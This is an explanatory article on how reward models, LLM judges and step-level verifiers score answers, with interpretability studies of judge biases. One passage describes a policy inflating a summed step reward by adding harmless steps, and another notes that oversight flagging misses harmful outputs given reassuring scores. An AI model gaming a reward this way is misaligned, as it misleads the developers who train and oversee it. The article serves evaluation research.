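# Scalar reward models, generative judges and step-level verifiers: how each fails and when to trust it

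## The three kinds of evaluator and how each produces a verdict

A single training run of a large language model can produce more answers than any team of people could grade, and many of those answers have no answer key. Developers therefore use evaluators, which are models whose output people or programs use as a judgment of another model's output. Where a developer can look up the right answer or run a test, a fixed rule is often enough. Liu, Xu and colleagues (2025) point out in *Enhancing Large Language Model Reasoning with Reward Models* that such rules need an accessible answer or specification, and that many of them give feedback only once the work is finished.

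Three designs are in common use. A scalar reward model is a language model with an added output layer that turns its internal state into one number for a whole answer. A generative judge is a language model that writes its verdict as text, with or without written reasoning before it. A step-level verifier, called a process reward model (PRM) in the research literature, scores each step of a reasoning chain.

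A short maths answer shows how they differ. Zhang, Hosseini and colleagues (2024), in *Generative Verifiers*, took it from a set of grade-school word problems. Tim cancels a cable package that costs 60 dollars a month and takes up streaming services. Netflix costs 10 dollars. Hulu and Disney Plus normally cost 10 dollars each, but he saves 20% by buying them as a bundle. How much does he save in all? Divided into four steps, a language model's answer runs like this:

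1. Cable costs 60 dollars a month.
2. Netflix costs 10 dollars.
3. The bundle of Hulu and Disney Plus costs 10 × 80% = 8 dollars.
4. Streaming costs 10 + 8 = 18 dollars, so Tim saves 60 − 18 = 42 dollars.

Step 3 is wrong because it ignores the word "each". Two services at 10 dollars each cost 20 dollars, the discount reduces that to 16, and Tim saves 34 dollars. The arithmetic in step 4 is correct, but its input is wrong. The answer is a fair test because it is fluent and plausible.

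### Scalar reward models

A language model converts the text it receives into a long list of numbers, its hidden state. The normal output layer turns that list into a probability for every possible next token (a word or piece of a word). To make a scalar reward model, a developer attaches a small layer with a single output. *BiasReducer* (2026), a paper on correcting the biases of such models, gives the usual form:

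r(q, x) = w · h(q, x) + b

Here q is the prompt, x the answer, h the hidden state, w a list of learned weights and b a constant. The layer multiplies each entry of h by its weight, sums the products and adds b. In the default arrangement Lambert describes in *Reward Modeling*, the layer uses the hidden state at the last token, when the model has processed the whole prompt and answer. The verdict on Tim's savings is then a single number, such as 0.4, with no explanation.

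What does 0.4 mean? By itself, nothing. The number gets its meaning from training, and the usual training data are pairs of answers to the same prompt in which a person has marked one as better. A formula that the statisticians Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952 links scores to such choices:

P(A preferred to B) = e^r(A) / (e^r(A) + e^r(B)) = 1 / (1 + e^−(r(A) − r(B)))

Suppose the model gives 1.2 to a correct answer of 34 dollars and 0.4 to the faulty answer of 42. The formula converts the difference of 0.8 into a 69% probability that a person would prefer the correct answer. Adding 5 to both scores makes them 6.2 and 5.4, but the difference is still 0.8, so the probability is still 69%.

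Training adjusts the weights to make the recorded human choices as probable as possible. For each pair the developer minimises the loss

loss = −log P(chosen preferred to rejected)

With the scores above, the loss is 0.37 if the human chose the correct answer and 1.17 if the human chose the faulty one. Training therefore changes the model most on pairs it ranks the wrong way round, and hardly at all on pairs it already ranks correctly by a wide margin.

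The loss compares only answers to the same prompt, so it does not fix the overall level of scores for each prompt. A model could add three points to every answer about cable bills, and none to answers about poetry, without changing the loss. The scores can rank two answers to Tim's question, but a rule such as "keep everything above 1.0" works across prompts only if their scores are comparable, which this training does not enforce.

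When answers are plainly right or wrong, developers can train the same kind of layer on single labelled answers instead of pairs. The model outputs a score between 0 and 1, and training moves the score toward 1 for correct answers and toward 0 for incorrect ones. Zhang and colleagues built their scalar comparison model this way, and it gave the 42-dollar answer 0.999. Liu and colleagues also describe training the model to reproduce absolute ratings, such as marks from human raters.

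Lambert traces the modern idea of a reward model to a 2018 research proposal on aligning AI agents with their users' intentions, and the pairwise loss for language models to papers from 2021 and 2022. The right-or-wrong variant goes back to a 2021 paper on grade-school maths. That version made a prediction after every token, and Lambert still reserves the name "outcome reward model" for this per-token design. Many other writers use the name for any model that judges a whole answer, so readers need to check what it means in each paper.

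### Generative judges

A generative judge keeps the language model's normal output layer and puts the question in words. In the single-answer format, the prompt contains the problem, the proposed solution and a question such as "Is the answer correct (Yes/No)?" The word that states the decision is the verdict token. A program could simply read off "Yes" or "No", but the model assigns a probability to each, and these carry more information. Zhang and colleagues use the probability of "Yes" as the score. Lee, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking Reward Models for Multi-Domain Test-Time Scaling*, first remove the probability that the model gives to irrelevant words:

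score = P(Yes) / (P(Yes) + P(No))

If "Yes" has a probability of 0.60 and "No" has 0.20, the score is 0.75.

The same approach works for marks on a scale. Suppose a judge marks two essays from 1 to 5. For the first, it gives "3" a probability of 0.3, "4" 0.5 and "5" 0.2. For the second, the probabilities are 0.15, 0.45 and 0.40. The most probable mark is 4 both times, so a program that reads only the top token reports a tie. Weighting each mark by its probability gives 3.9 and 4.25. *Improving LLM-as-a-Judge Inference with the Judgment Distribution* (2025) compared the two methods and found that the weighted average did better in 92 of 120 cases. Anyone whose software exposes token probabilities can make this improvement with almost no extra work.

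In the paired format, the judge receives two answers and names the better one. A widely copied prompt from 2023, which Lambert reproduces, calls for a short explanation followed by "A", "B" or "C", where "C" is a tie. It also includes an instruction to ignore the answers' order and length, but the judge may still favor whichever answer comes first. Developers therefore often run the comparison twice, with the order swapped, and average the results. If a judge prefers the 34-dollar answer with probability 0.80 when it comes first and 0.60 when it comes second, the order-averaged preference is 0.70. The number of calls grows quickly with the number of answers. Sixteen answers make 120 pairs, which take 240 calls in both orders, compared with 16 calls in the single-answer format.

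The judge can also write out its reasoning before it reaches the verdict token. This text becomes part of its input, so the probability of "Yes" now depends on the reasoning. Zhang and colleagues gave the cable answer to a judge that they had trained to reason this way. It checked the solution step by step, calculated that the bundle should cost 16 dollars, and concluded "No". It gave the answer a score of 0.0015, while the scalar model gave it 0.999. They picked this case as an illustration, so it shows what written checking can catch but not how often. In a second example, on the equation of a line, the same judge also found the mistake but scored the wrong solution 0.438, only just below an even chance. That problem came from a harder set than the one the judge had trained on.

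The judge's reasoning varies from one sample to the next. Averaging several samples smooths out occasional mistakes, and Zhang and colleagues used 32 samples as standard, but it doesn't help when the judge makes the same mistake most of the time. Suppose a developer asks for three separate checks of the cable answer. In two of them the judge misses the word "each" and ends with "Yes" probabilities of 0.95 and 0.90. In the third it notices the word and ends at 0.10. The average is 0.65, so a program that accepts everything above 0.5 accepts the wrong answer. Averaging also doesn't help when the sampling temperature is set to zero, a common practice that Lambert mentions, because the judge then chooses its most probable token every time and repeated checks come out the same.

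Some generative judges are ordinary language models prompted to evaluate responses, a practice known as LLM-as-a-judge. Others are trained further on verification. Some recent methods give the judge a rubric, which is an explicit list of criteria, or have it write one before it decides. Liu and colleagues find this attractive for open-ended tasks because a rubric makes the standard visible and easier to audit. They also warn that a rubric missing a requirement can produce a misleading score even when the written feedback reads well.

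### Step-level verifiers

A step-level verifier scores each step of an answer separately, so the answer must first be divided into steps, usually by a mechanical rule. Lee and colleagues split the text at blank lines, as do Zhang, Zheng and colleagues (2025) in *The Lessons of Developing Process Reward Models in Mathematical Reasoning*, a paper from the Qwen team at Alibaba. Blank lines reflect layout rather than meaning, so this rule can divide an argument too finely. Zhao, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *GenPRM*, avoid this by beginning the answer with "Step 1:" so that the answering model numbers its own steps.

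In the scalar version, the added output layer operates at the last token of each step. Zheng, Zhu and colleagues (2025), in *A Survey of Process Reward Models*, write the score of step t as

r(t) = σ(f(problem, steps 1 to t))

where f is the verifier's raw output and σ squeezes it into the range from 0 to 1. The verifier judges step 3 in the light of steps 1 and 2, without the benefit of step 4. It can still score the entire chain in one pass, because a language model computes a hidden state at every token anyway.

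Suppose the four steps of the cable answer receive 0.98, 0.95, 0.40 and 0.90. The verifier has located the trouble. Someone who wants to know where an answer went wrong can stop here, but a program that must choose between whole answers needs one figure per answer. The rule that produces it is the aggregation rule, and the choice of rule can reverse the verdict:

| Aggregation rule | Score for the cable answer | Verdict with a cut-off of 0.5 |
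|---|---|---|
| Minimum | 0.40 | Reject |
| Product | 0.34 | Reject |
| Mean | 0.81 | Accept |
| Last step | 0.90 | Accept |

The minimum scores a chain by its weakest step. The product is easier to interpret because, if each score is the probability that a step is correct given that the earlier ones are, the product is the probability that the whole chain is correct. Lightman, Kosaraju and colleagues (2023) defined their score this way in *Let's Verify Step by Step* and acknowledged that it is slightly biased against solutions with more steps. Ten steps at 0.95 each have a product of 0.60, and twenty have a product of 0.36. The mean has the opposite weakness, since many trivial correct steps can hide one fatal error.

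In practice, the choice of rule has made little difference. Lightman and colleagues had their verifier choose among 1,860 solutions to each problem in a set of competition-style maths questions. It chose a correct solution for 78.2% of problems when it scored solutions by the product of their step scores, and for 77.6% when it used the minimum. Lee and colleagues tried all four rules and found only marginal differences, with the minimum slightly ahead overall.

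Zhang and colleagues on the Qwen team found that the best rule for combining step scores depends on how the verifier was trained. Some developers train a verifier on how often fresh attempts, continued from a given step, reach the right final answer. Each score is then a forecast of eventual success. The last forecast already accounts for the whole chain, so multiplying the forecasts counts the same risk several times. For these verifiers, using the last step's score gave clearly better selections. For verifiers trained on judgments by people or another model about whether each step is correct, the product and the minimum did better. Users therefore need to know how a step-level verifier was trained before choosing a rule.

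The distinction between judging outcomes and judging steps dates from a 2022 paper on grade-school maths. Lightman and colleagues, then at OpenAI, made step-level judging widely known a year later, when they released about 800,000 human labels on individual steps.

### Two choices, four designs

The three kinds of evaluator can overlap, because a developer chooses whether the verdict comes from an added output layer or from text and, separately, whether it covers the whole answer or a single step. Lee and colleagues train and compare all four combinations, and the table uses their abbreviations.

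| | Whole answer | Each step |
|---|---|---|
| Number from an added layer | Scalar reward model (dORM) | Scalar step-level verifier (dPRM) |
| Verdict in text | Generative judge (gORM) | Generative step-level verifier (gPRM) |

An evaluator's running time depends largely on whether it scores through an added layer or reasons in text. An added layer needs a single pass over the answer, while a model that reasons in text must generate its check token by token, often several times. Lee and colleagues measured 0.0005 seconds per answer for both scalar designs, 0.031 for the generative step-level verifier and 0.057 for the generative judge, which took more than a hundred times as long as its scalar counterpart. *Process Reward Models That Think* (2025) notes that scalar step-level verifiers use a fixed amount of computation and are hard to interpret, whereas a generative one can use more computation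 on a check by reasoning for longer.

GenPRM, by Zhao and colleagues, is an example of the fourth design. For each step, the model writes an analysis in ordinary language and then a short Python program to test the step. A computer runs the program and adds the result to the model's input. The model then produces "Yes" or "No", and the probability of "Yes" is the step's score. On step 3 of the cable answer, the program might compute 2 × 10 × 0.8 and print 16, which contradicts the 8 in the solution. The developer can repeat the procedure several times per step and average the results.

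Zhao and colleagues tested GenPRM on ProcessBench, a set of maths solutions in which the evaluator must find the first wrong step or report that there is none. The F1 score is high only if the evaluator does well on both flawed and flawless solutions. In their cleanest comparison, the versions were trained on the same problems and labels. A version with 7 billion parameters that answers "Yes" or "No" directly scored 60.0. The version that reasons and runs code scored 75.2 with one check per step and 80.5 with eight. Most of the gain came from the written reasoning. With eight checks, the same trained model scored 79.3 on reasoning alone, so writing and running code added only 1.2 points.

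GenPRM's margin over scalar verifiers depends on which one it is compared with. A scalar model of the same size, trained on human step labels, scored 56.5. The Qwen team's 7-billion-parameter verifier scored 73.5, close to GenPRM's single-check result, but it required about fifteen times as much training data. QwQ-32B, the general reasoning model that generated GenPRM's training examples, scored 83.7 with only a prompt. This is higher than any version of GenPRM, including the 32-billion-parameter one, which somewhat weakens the case for specialised training. GenPRM's achievement is to put most of QwQ-32B's ability into a much smaller model.

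Generative step-level verifiers reach a final score in different ways. GenPRM produces one score per step and needs an aggregation rule to combine them. The verifier that Lee and colleagues tested writes a verdict on each step in turn and stops at the first error. It then answers whether the solution is correct, and the probability of "Yes" is the score for the chain. The model has learned to answer "No" whenever it has marked any step as wrong, so in effect it applies a strict form of the minimum without an explicit formula.

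Some evaluators don't fit neatly into the table's division between number and text. The verifier of Lightman and colleagues has no added layer. It predicts a single token after each step, "positive", "negative" or "neutral", and takes the probability of that token without writing any reasoning. Its output layer places it with the generative designs, but it is closer to a scalar model in speed and behaviour, and Zhao and colleagues group such verifiers with the classifiers. Liu and colleagues describe a hybrid called CLoud, which writes a critique and then passes it to an added layer that outputs a number. When a paper reports on a "generative" evaluator, the label matters less than whether the model writes reasoning before its verdict and where the final number comes from.

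### What people use evaluators for

The same evaluator can serve several purposes, each of which depends on a different property of the score. The simplest is ranking samples. In best-of-N selection, a model writes N answers to one question and the program keeps the one with the highest score. Only the order of scores among answers to the same prompt matters, so the arbitrary offset in Bradley-Terry scores does no harm. Step-level verifiers can also rank unfinished answers. A search program could abandon Tim's solution after step 3 and use the saved computation to try a different continuation. Zheng and colleagues list several systems that search this way.

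A second use is as the reward in reinforcement learning, where a developer repeatedly adjusts a model, called the policy, so that its answers score higher. *Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning-Based LLM Reasoning* (Pan, Liang and Lin, 2026) describes how each kind of score is used. A whole-answer score arrives at the final token and every earlier token gets zero, so the policy receives no direct information about which part of its answer earned the reward. Step scores arrive at the end of each step, and the policy is trained to maximise their sum. For the cable answer that sum is 0.98 + 0.95 + 0.40 + 0.90 = 3.23. The policy can raise it just by adding harmless steps, since one more scored at 0.90 brings the total to 4.13. Extra steps lower the product of the scores but raise their sum, so a verifier that ranks finished answers sensibly may still push a policy in the wrong direction.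 Training also strains the evaluator in a way that ranking a few samples does not, because the policy keeps changing in whatever way raises the score.

Developers also use evaluators to filter data, keeping the better answers to train the next model. If they use a fixed cut-off, a given score has to indicate the same quality across thousands of different prompts, which training only on pairs of answers does not guarantee. One remedy is to keep the best answer to each prompt, whatever its score. The evaluator then only has to rank answers to the same prompt, but when all of them are poor, a poor answer is kept.

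In oversight, an evaluator can flag outputs for a person to review. The person sees only the flagged outputs, so a harmful output with a reassuring score goes unread, while a low threshold for flagging produces many false alarms. Whoever sets the threshold needs to know how often the evaluator errs in each direction, which an overall accuracy figure doesn't show. They also need a separate test of whether the score can safely be read as a probability of error. A step-level verifier or a judge that writes out its reasons has an advantage here because it gives the reviewer a place to start looking.

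The last use is reporting results. Several public chatbot comparisons, including AlpacaEval and Arena-Hard, use a generative judge instead of human voters and publish the totals. Occasional wrong verdicts have a limited effect on a score averaged over hundreds of questions, but a consistent preference for longer answers, or for answers from the judge's own model family, does not average out and can change which system ranks first.

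## Where the verdict forms inside the network

When a judge picks the wrong answer, its computation may never have separated the better answer from the worse one, or it may have separated them and then lost the difference before producing the verdict token. In the first case, a developer needs a better judge. In the second, the current judge contains information worth recovering. The written verdict looks the same either way, so researchers have to examine the numbers inside the network to tell which failure occurred.

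### Tools for looking inside a judge

A language model processes text in a stack of layers, often 32 of them in a model with 8 billion parameters. It keeps a hidden state at every token, and each layer adds to that state. Attention heads bring in information from earlier tokens, while feed-forward blocks transform the numbers at a single token. The numbers in all these parts are called activations. The verdict token appears at the end of the prompt, so the information that determines it must reach the last position before the top layer. Researchers often give depth as a fraction, so layer 16 of 32 is at 0.5.

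The simplest tool is the logit lens, which applies the model's output layer to the hidden state at an intermediate layer, as though the network ended there, to show which verdict comes out. This needs no training, but it finds only information that the output layer can already decode. A probe, which is a small classifier trained on the activations to predict human labels, can find more. Training the probe leaves the judge unchanged.

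Activation patching tests which activations cause a verdict. Suppose a judge comparing two answers to the question about Tim's streaming bill outputs "A" when the correct answer of 34 dollars comes first and "B" when it comes second. A researcher runs the first prompt up to layer 10, replaces the hidden state at the last position with the one saved from the second prompt, and lets the remaining layers finish. If the verdict is still "A", the information that settles it has not yet reached that position. If the same swap at layer 20 changes the verdict to "B", the information has arrived by then. Researchers can also remove a component's output (ablation) or push the activations in a chosen direction (steering).

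*Opening LLM Judges* (Mukherjee and Sitaram, 2026) distinguishes three claims that can be confused in such experiments. The first is that a probe can decode the answer people prefer from the activations. The second is that editing the activations changes the verdict. The third, and the hardest to establish, is that the judge used the decoded information to reach its verdict.

The cable question shows why the last claim doesn't follow from the other two. Suppose layer 20 holds a trace of the overlooked word "each", left over from ordinary reading, and a record of each answer's length. Suppose also that the verdict depends only on length, so the trace plays no part in it. A probe could still find the correct answer from the trace, and a patch that copied the whole hidden state would still flip the verdict, because it would copy the length record too. Mukherjee and Sitaram present evidence for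 decoding and for the effect of edits, but make no claim about whether the judge uses the decoded information. Their data are another reason to separate the claims, since across 39 judges, the depth at which a patch first flips the verdict has almost no correlation (0.06) with how much a probe improves on that judge.

### What a probe recovers

The study covers 64 open-weight evaluators, from 0.36 billion to 405 billion parameters, and 14 published datasets. Fifty of the evaluators are generative judges that compare pairs of answers. The hardest test is the adversarial part of LLMBar, which contains pairs in which the worse answer looks better on the surface.

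On those adversarial pairs, the judges' verdicts matched the human label 0.483 of the time. Averaging over both orders usually helps, but here it lowered the figure to 0.456, further below the 0.5 expected by chance. The judges' preference for a position had partly masked their preference for length, and averaging cancelled only the position preference. The same judges reached a median of 0.89 on the benchmark's easy pairs, so they were not simply incapable of the task. A probe trained on their activations reached 0.846 on the adversarial pairs.

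That number should be discounted, because the shorter answer is usually right on this benchmark and always picking it scores 0.799. A probe that had learned only to measure length would therefore score well. To control for this, Mukherjee and Sitaram removed the influence of nine surface features, including length, position and formatting, and trained the probe again. It still scored 0.686. The same procedure with randomly shuffled labels scored 0.507, which rules out that the probe was merely fitting noise. On a subset balanced for length, a probe scored 0.684 and the order-averaged verdict scored 0.482.

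The better estimate of what the activations hold about quality is 0.686, which is well below 0.846 but well above the verdict's score. Reversing every verdict would give only 0.544, so the probe does more than reverse a biased judge's verdicts. However, the control covers only the measured features, and some other superficial cue could account for part of the remaining signal.

The gain varies greatly between benchmarks. The table gives average accuracy over the 50 judges. "Length alone" is a classifier that uses only the lengths of the answers. The small probe receives one number per layer, the logit lens's reading of the verdict at that layer. The larger probe receives a compressed form of the activations.

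| Benchmark | Length alone | Order-averaged verdict | Small probe | Larger probe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RewardBench 2 | 0.96 | 0.684 | 0.840 | 0.907 |
| LLMBar, adversarial | 0.80 | 0.456 | 0.758 | 0.846 |
| RewardBench, easy | 0.77 | 0.815 | 0.868 | 0.879 |
| MT-Bench | 0.62 | 0.697 | 0.739 | 0.756 |
| Chatbot Arena | 0.59 | 0.616 | 0.623 | 0.631 |
| JudgeBench | 0.52 | 0.545 | 0.540 | 0.548 |
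| PKU-SafeRLHF | 0.51 | 0.608 | 0.622 | 0.647 |
| HH-RLHF | 0.49 | 0.582 | 0.563 | 0.555 |

The small probe outperforms the verdict from a single order on all eight benchmarks, by 0.117 on average. Averaging the verdict over both orders is a fairer baseline, because it needs no labels and the probe already requires both orders. The small probe's average gain over that baseline is 0.07, mostly from RewardBench 2 and LLMBar, and it does slightly worse than the baseline on JudgeBench and HH-RLHF.

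### When the verdict becomes settled

Mukherjee and Sitaram patched the hidden states of 41 judges to find where the verdict forms. For each pair of answers, they copied in the hidden state at the last position from a run with the answers swapped. They repeated this at ten depths and noted the earliest one at which most verdicts flipped. The median of these depths was 0.58, while the logit lens first matched the final verdict at a median depth of 0.91. Of the 39 judges with both measurements, 34 had an earlier layer for patching than for the logit lens.

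The two depths are compatible because, by the middle of the network, the last position can hold enough information to determine the verdict in a form that later layers can process but the output layer cannot yet decode. The depth of 0.58 is approximate because it comes from a coarse grid and only 8 to 12 pairs per judge.

*Beyond Scores* (Vasava and Jiang, 2026) examines two open models trained to grade text, layer by layer. Themis derives from Llama-3-8B and Prometheus from Mistral-7B, and each has 32 layers. Vasava and Jiang used GPT-4o to insert one known error at a time into news summaries, such as a swapped name, a wrong number or a mismatched tense. They then copied activations from the run on the clean summary into the run on the damaged one and measured how far this restored the original rating.

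Both judges work in two stages, divided at about layer 15. In the early layers, the feed-forward blocks register the error at the altered token. Attention heads compare that token with other text and carry the result to the last position, which in Themis happens mainly at layers 13 to 15. In the later layers, the feed-forward blocks turn the result into a rating. The logit lens shows almost nothing until the rating appears abruptly, at layer 26 in Themis and layer 25 in Prometheus. Vasava and Jiang found the same layers when they repeated the test on a second set of news summaries, written in a much more condensed style.

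The original Llama-3-8B, which had not been trained as a judge, carried information to the last position along the same route as Themis, and its rating became readable at layer 28. Its lower feed-forward blocks contributed more to the rating at the last position than those of Themis did (0.056 against 0.010, on a scale where 1 means full recovery of the clean rating). Training Themis to judge seems to have sharpened a process that the base model already had.

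This account covers only the errors that the judges caught, because the researchers kept only pairs in which the rating changed, so it does not explain why a judge overlooks an error. The exact layers where the verdict forms also differ between judges and tasks. When Mukherjee and Sitaram had judges score single answers against a rubric, the decision formed in the last tenth of the network's depth, much later than for pairs.

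### How position and length affect the verdict

Position bias comes partly from a small number of attention heads. When Mukherjee and Sitaram switched off the heads with the largest effect, the bias fell by 33 to 54%, compared with about 3% for randomly chosen heads. Switching off heads selected on one benchmark also cut the bias by 51% on others, so the same heads cause much of the bias across benchmarks.

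The judge's hidden state contains a direction that tracks answer length, and moving along it changes the judge's preference. Removing this direction changed measured length bias from 0.41 to −0.11 but did not improve agreement with human labels. Removing the bias eliminates one cause of error, but it doesn't give the output layer access to the evidence it needs to choose correctly. Developers who remove a bias should therefore measure accuracy separately.

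Direct logit attribution, a common shortcut for finding the responsible components, could mislead anyone who repeats this work. It credits each component with what it adds directly to the final verdict. Its ranking of components had a correlation of only 0.31 with the ranking Mukherjee and Sitaram obtained by removing components and watching the result. About 82% of the effect they measured was indirect, meaning that one component changed the input of later ones, which direct attribution misses. Attribution was highest at layer 30, while the causal effect was largest at layer 18.

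### One judgment, several output formats

A judge's answer can also change with the form of the question. Feldhus, Baeumel and colleagues (2026), in *Judge Circuits Explain Format-Induced Inconsistency in LLM-as-a-Judge*, give the example of two sentences that both describe a boy jumping into a lake. Gemma-3-12B rated their similarity 3 out of 5, but answered "No" when asked in yes-or-no form whether they were similar.

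To find the source of such conflicts, Feldhus and colleagues traced which connections mattered when a model gave a text a 1-to-5 rating and which mattered when it gave the same text a category label. They studied five open models on five tasks, including grammar, similarity of meaning and preference between answers. The connections common to both formats form a shared core in the middle and late layers, which they call the Latent Evaluator. Separate branches near the top of the network convert its output into a digit or a word. In Gemma-3-12B, on the grammar task, 3 of the 17 attention heads they analysed served both formats, 9 served only the rating and 5 served only the label.

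They chose the connections with a gradient-based estimate. This could mislead in the same way as direct attribution, so they also tested the connections by intervention. Starting from a run on a corrupted prompt, they restored the most important connections one group at a time. In 21 of 25 combinations of model and task, restoring 200 connections or fewer recovered nearly all the difference in rating. Gemma-3-12B has about 1.46 million candidate connections on the grammar task.

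To test whether the models need the shared core for everything or mainly for judgment, the researchers switched it off and asked the models factual questions. Without the core, the models' judgment collapsed. Their factual knowledge suffered too, but in four of the models it nearly always suffered less than when the researchers switched off a random set of components of the same size. Qwen2.5-7B fell from 78% to 48% on clinical knowledge without the core, and to about 20% with random removals.

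Gemma-3-12B was the exception. Its score on clinical knowledge fell from 79% to 18% without the core, compared with 56% after random removals. Switching off three attention heads in the core lowered the score by 16 points. In this model, judging and recalling facts share components, so an edit meant to repair one may damage the other. The larger Gemma-3-27B did not show the same damage on these questions. But on a test of pure recall, in which a model completes factual sentences without answer options, both Gemma models did worse without the core, while the Qwen and Llama models did not. Both Gemma models therefore show some overlap between judging and recall.

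The evidence that the core is stable and the output branches are fragile is less consistent. Feldhus and colleagues saved the core's activations from a prompt that led to a top rating, then inserted them into a yes-or-no prompt that normally produced a negative label. If the core carries a judgment that any format can express, the label should turn positive. In Qwen2.5-7B, it did in at least 99% of cases on four of the five tasks. Across the other four models, the label flipped in more than half of cases in only 2 of 19 model-task combinations. In Gemma-3-27B, it flipped in 96.8% of cases on sentence similarity but only 0.7% on a task with three competing labels.

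The researchers attribute the failures mainly to output branches that do not respond to the inserted pattern, but acknowledge that the core's own activations may be format-specific in those models. In further tests, pushing along a single direction still changed the output, which favours the first explanation. The evidence for a judgment shared across formats is strong for Qwen2.5-7B and suggestive for the other models.

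For a user, the output format is part of the evaluator, so comparing a judge that gives ratings with one that answers yes or no partly measures the difference between formats. It may also be possible to bypass the output branch. Feldhus and colleagues read ratings from a single direction in the core, without training on human labels. On small sets of preference data, this did better than using the model's top token in four of five models. Where the output scale matched the human scale, as with one-to-five-star reviews, averaging the possible ratings weighted by their probabilities worked better, and it requires no access to activations.

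### Output layers and token probabilities

Scalar reward models have no verdict token, but their output layer can also lose information. Mukherjee and Sitaram tested nine of them and found that the correlation with human labels was 0.2 to 0.3 higher for a reading from a middle layer than for the model's own score. In one summary, the correlation rises from 0.055 at the output layer to 0.355 at the best layer. Picking the best of many layers always inflates the result somewhat, so a developer should choose the layer on one set of labels and test it on another. Even so, if a reward model's scores are poor but its weights are available, it may be premature to replace the model before checking its inner layers.

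Another way to get a score is to skip the output layer altogether and use the probability that a language model assigns to the answer's own words. This is called an implicit reward model, and its score is

r(x, y) = β · log( P(y | x) / P_ref(y | x) )

where P(y | x) is the probability of answer y to prompt x, P_ref is usually the probability under the model before training, and β is a fixed constant. The score rises when training has made the answer more probable. Developers get such a model for free when they use direct preference optimisation (DPO), a method that trains a policy directly on preferred and rejected answers. It differs from a judge that answers "Yes", because there the score comes from one token written about the answer.

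*Why is Your Language Model a Poor Implicit Reward Model?* (Razin, Lin and colleagues, 2025) compares implicit models with models that have an added output layer, both trained from the same language models on the same pairs with the same loss. In a small controlled test, the preferred answers agreed with a statement, in wordings such as "In my view, the answer is yes", and the rejected ones disagreed. Both designs ranked these answers perfectly. When the researchers reworded the answers, so that agreement became "My response would be certainly", the models with an output layer still ranked every pair correctly, but the implicit models were right about 2% of the time.

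A score of 2% is much worse than guessing, and the mathematics of training explains how it can happen. If the hidden states stay fixed, one training step on a pair changes an output-layer model's score for a new answer in proportion to

h(new) · ( h(chosen) − h(rejected) )

where h is the hidden state after the whole answer. A paraphrase of the chosen answer has a similar hidden state, so its score rises too. The corresponding formula for an implicit model compares the answers token by token, and the contribution of a pair of tokens can turn negative when the tokens differ but would fit in the same place. The reason is that the probabilities of all possible next tokens must add up to 1. Training that makes "yes" more likely takes probability away from "certainly", although the two mean the same thing here.

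The effect is smaller on ordinary data and reverses in some conditions. The table shows average accuracy for six language models with 1 to 8 billion parameters. The "Yes" token column is for generative judges that give a verdict without written reasoning.

| Trained on | Tested on | Output layer | "Yes" token | Answer's own tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chat | Similar chat | 0.752 | 0.714 | 0.646 |
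| Chat | Paraphrased or translated chat | 0.665 | 0.666 | 0.602 |
| Chat | Maths and code | 0.621 | 0.616 | 0.720 |
| Maths | Similar maths | 0.971 | 0.979 | 0.972 |
| Maths | Maths in another style | 0.988 | 0.918 | 0.515 |
| Maths | Chat and code | 0.505 | 0.563 | 0.517 |

Razin and colleagues also tested a rival explanation, that implicit models do worse because they must learn to produce good answers as well as recognise them. They used a puzzle in which checking a route through a graph is easy and finding one is hard. The implicit model recognised correct routes 99.3% of the time without ever producing one, so having to learn to produce answers does not explain why implicit models do worse.

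A judge whose score comes from a "Yes" token behaved much like a model with an output layer. Both scores come from a summary formed after the whole answer, while an implicit model adds up evidence from each word. Implicit scores are therefore risky when wording varies, as it does in most comparisons between answers from different models. In these data, implicit models had an advantage over the others after the subject changed from chat to maths and code, but the reason isn't fully understood. A developer who wants to use an implicit model can have another model paraphrase some labelled answers and check that the ranking stays the same.

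### When a probe is worth training

The table of eight benchmarks suggests a quick test to run before looking at activations. Mukherjee and Sitaram measure how accurately length alone predicts the human labels, and compare this accuracy with the small probe's later gain over the single-order verdict. The two have a rank correlation of 0.90 across the benchmarks. The correlation holds when any one benchmark is left out, and when the length-only accuracy from one run is used to predict the gain in another. Weak judges explain little of it, since the judges' average accuracy predicts the gain poorly (0.21).

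Part of this correlation is almost built in. The probe is trained on human labels, so where length predicts those labels, it can score well by using length. On RewardBench 2, the length-only classifier scores 0.96, beating even the larger probe. Some information beyond length remains there, because a probe still scores 0.086 above its shuffled control after the surface features are removed. But a high score reflects the test set as much as the judge. If length will not predict quality in use, a developer should rebalance the data before relying on a probe trained on them.

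Mukherjee and Sitaram also tested a case where reading the activations should not help. A judge that scores one answer at a time against a rubric has no second answer whose position or length could bias a comparison. On two sets of human rubric scores for text in Indian languages, the probe did no better than the judge's written score. This result supports their prediction less than it first appears to, because correlation with the human scores was close to zero for both the written scores (−0.006 and 0.013) and the probes (0.017 and −0.053). Nothing in the judge seemed to track the human scores, so the test could not show whether probing helps. An earlier method that combined score-token outputs from several layers did improve rubric scoring, so developers with such a task have reason to test the idea on their own labels.

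A probe can also help a judge abstain, which means passing doubtful cases to a person. The usual signal is the verdict margin, the difference between the probabilities of the two verdicts. On adversarial LLMBar this signal was misleading, because the judges were more confident when they were wrong. On a measure that rewards being right in the most confident cases, the margin scored 0.431 there and the probe's confidence scored 0.822. On RewardBench 2 they scored 0.744 and 0.921. The probe had no advantage on Chatbot Arena and did slightly worse than the margin on JudgeBench and HH-RLHF, so the length test is also a guide to when a probe can help with abstention.

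The labels used to train a probe could instead be used to prompt or train the judge. With 256 labels, the small probe averaged 0.682 across 24 combinations of judge and benchmark, compared with 0.617 for telling the judge to ignore length and position and 0.581 for a majority vote over five samples. In a separate comparison with 256 labels, fine-tuning with LoRA, which trains a small set of added weights, reached 0.724, against 0.634 for the probe and 0.550 for the original verdict. A full fine-tune of one 24-billion-parameter judge, with untuned settings, scored 0.659 against the probe's 0.753. The probe is appealing because it is simple, with 41 learned numbers for that judge, and leaves the model unchanged.

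The procedure that follows from this evidence is short:

1. Collect human-labelled pairs of answers from the same source as the pairs the judge will face.
2. Train a classifier that sees only the lengths of the two answers, and measure its accuracy on pairs held out from training.
3. If the accuracy is below about 0.75, use the order-averaged verdict and stop.
4. If it is higher, run the judge on each pair in both orders, save the activations at the position where the verdict token would appear, and average them over the orders.
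5. Train a small, regularised logistic regression on these activations, and repeat the training with shuffled labels as a control.
6. Compare the probe with the order-averaged verdict and with length alone, on held-out pairs that include a subset balanced for length. Keep the probe only if it wins on that subset.

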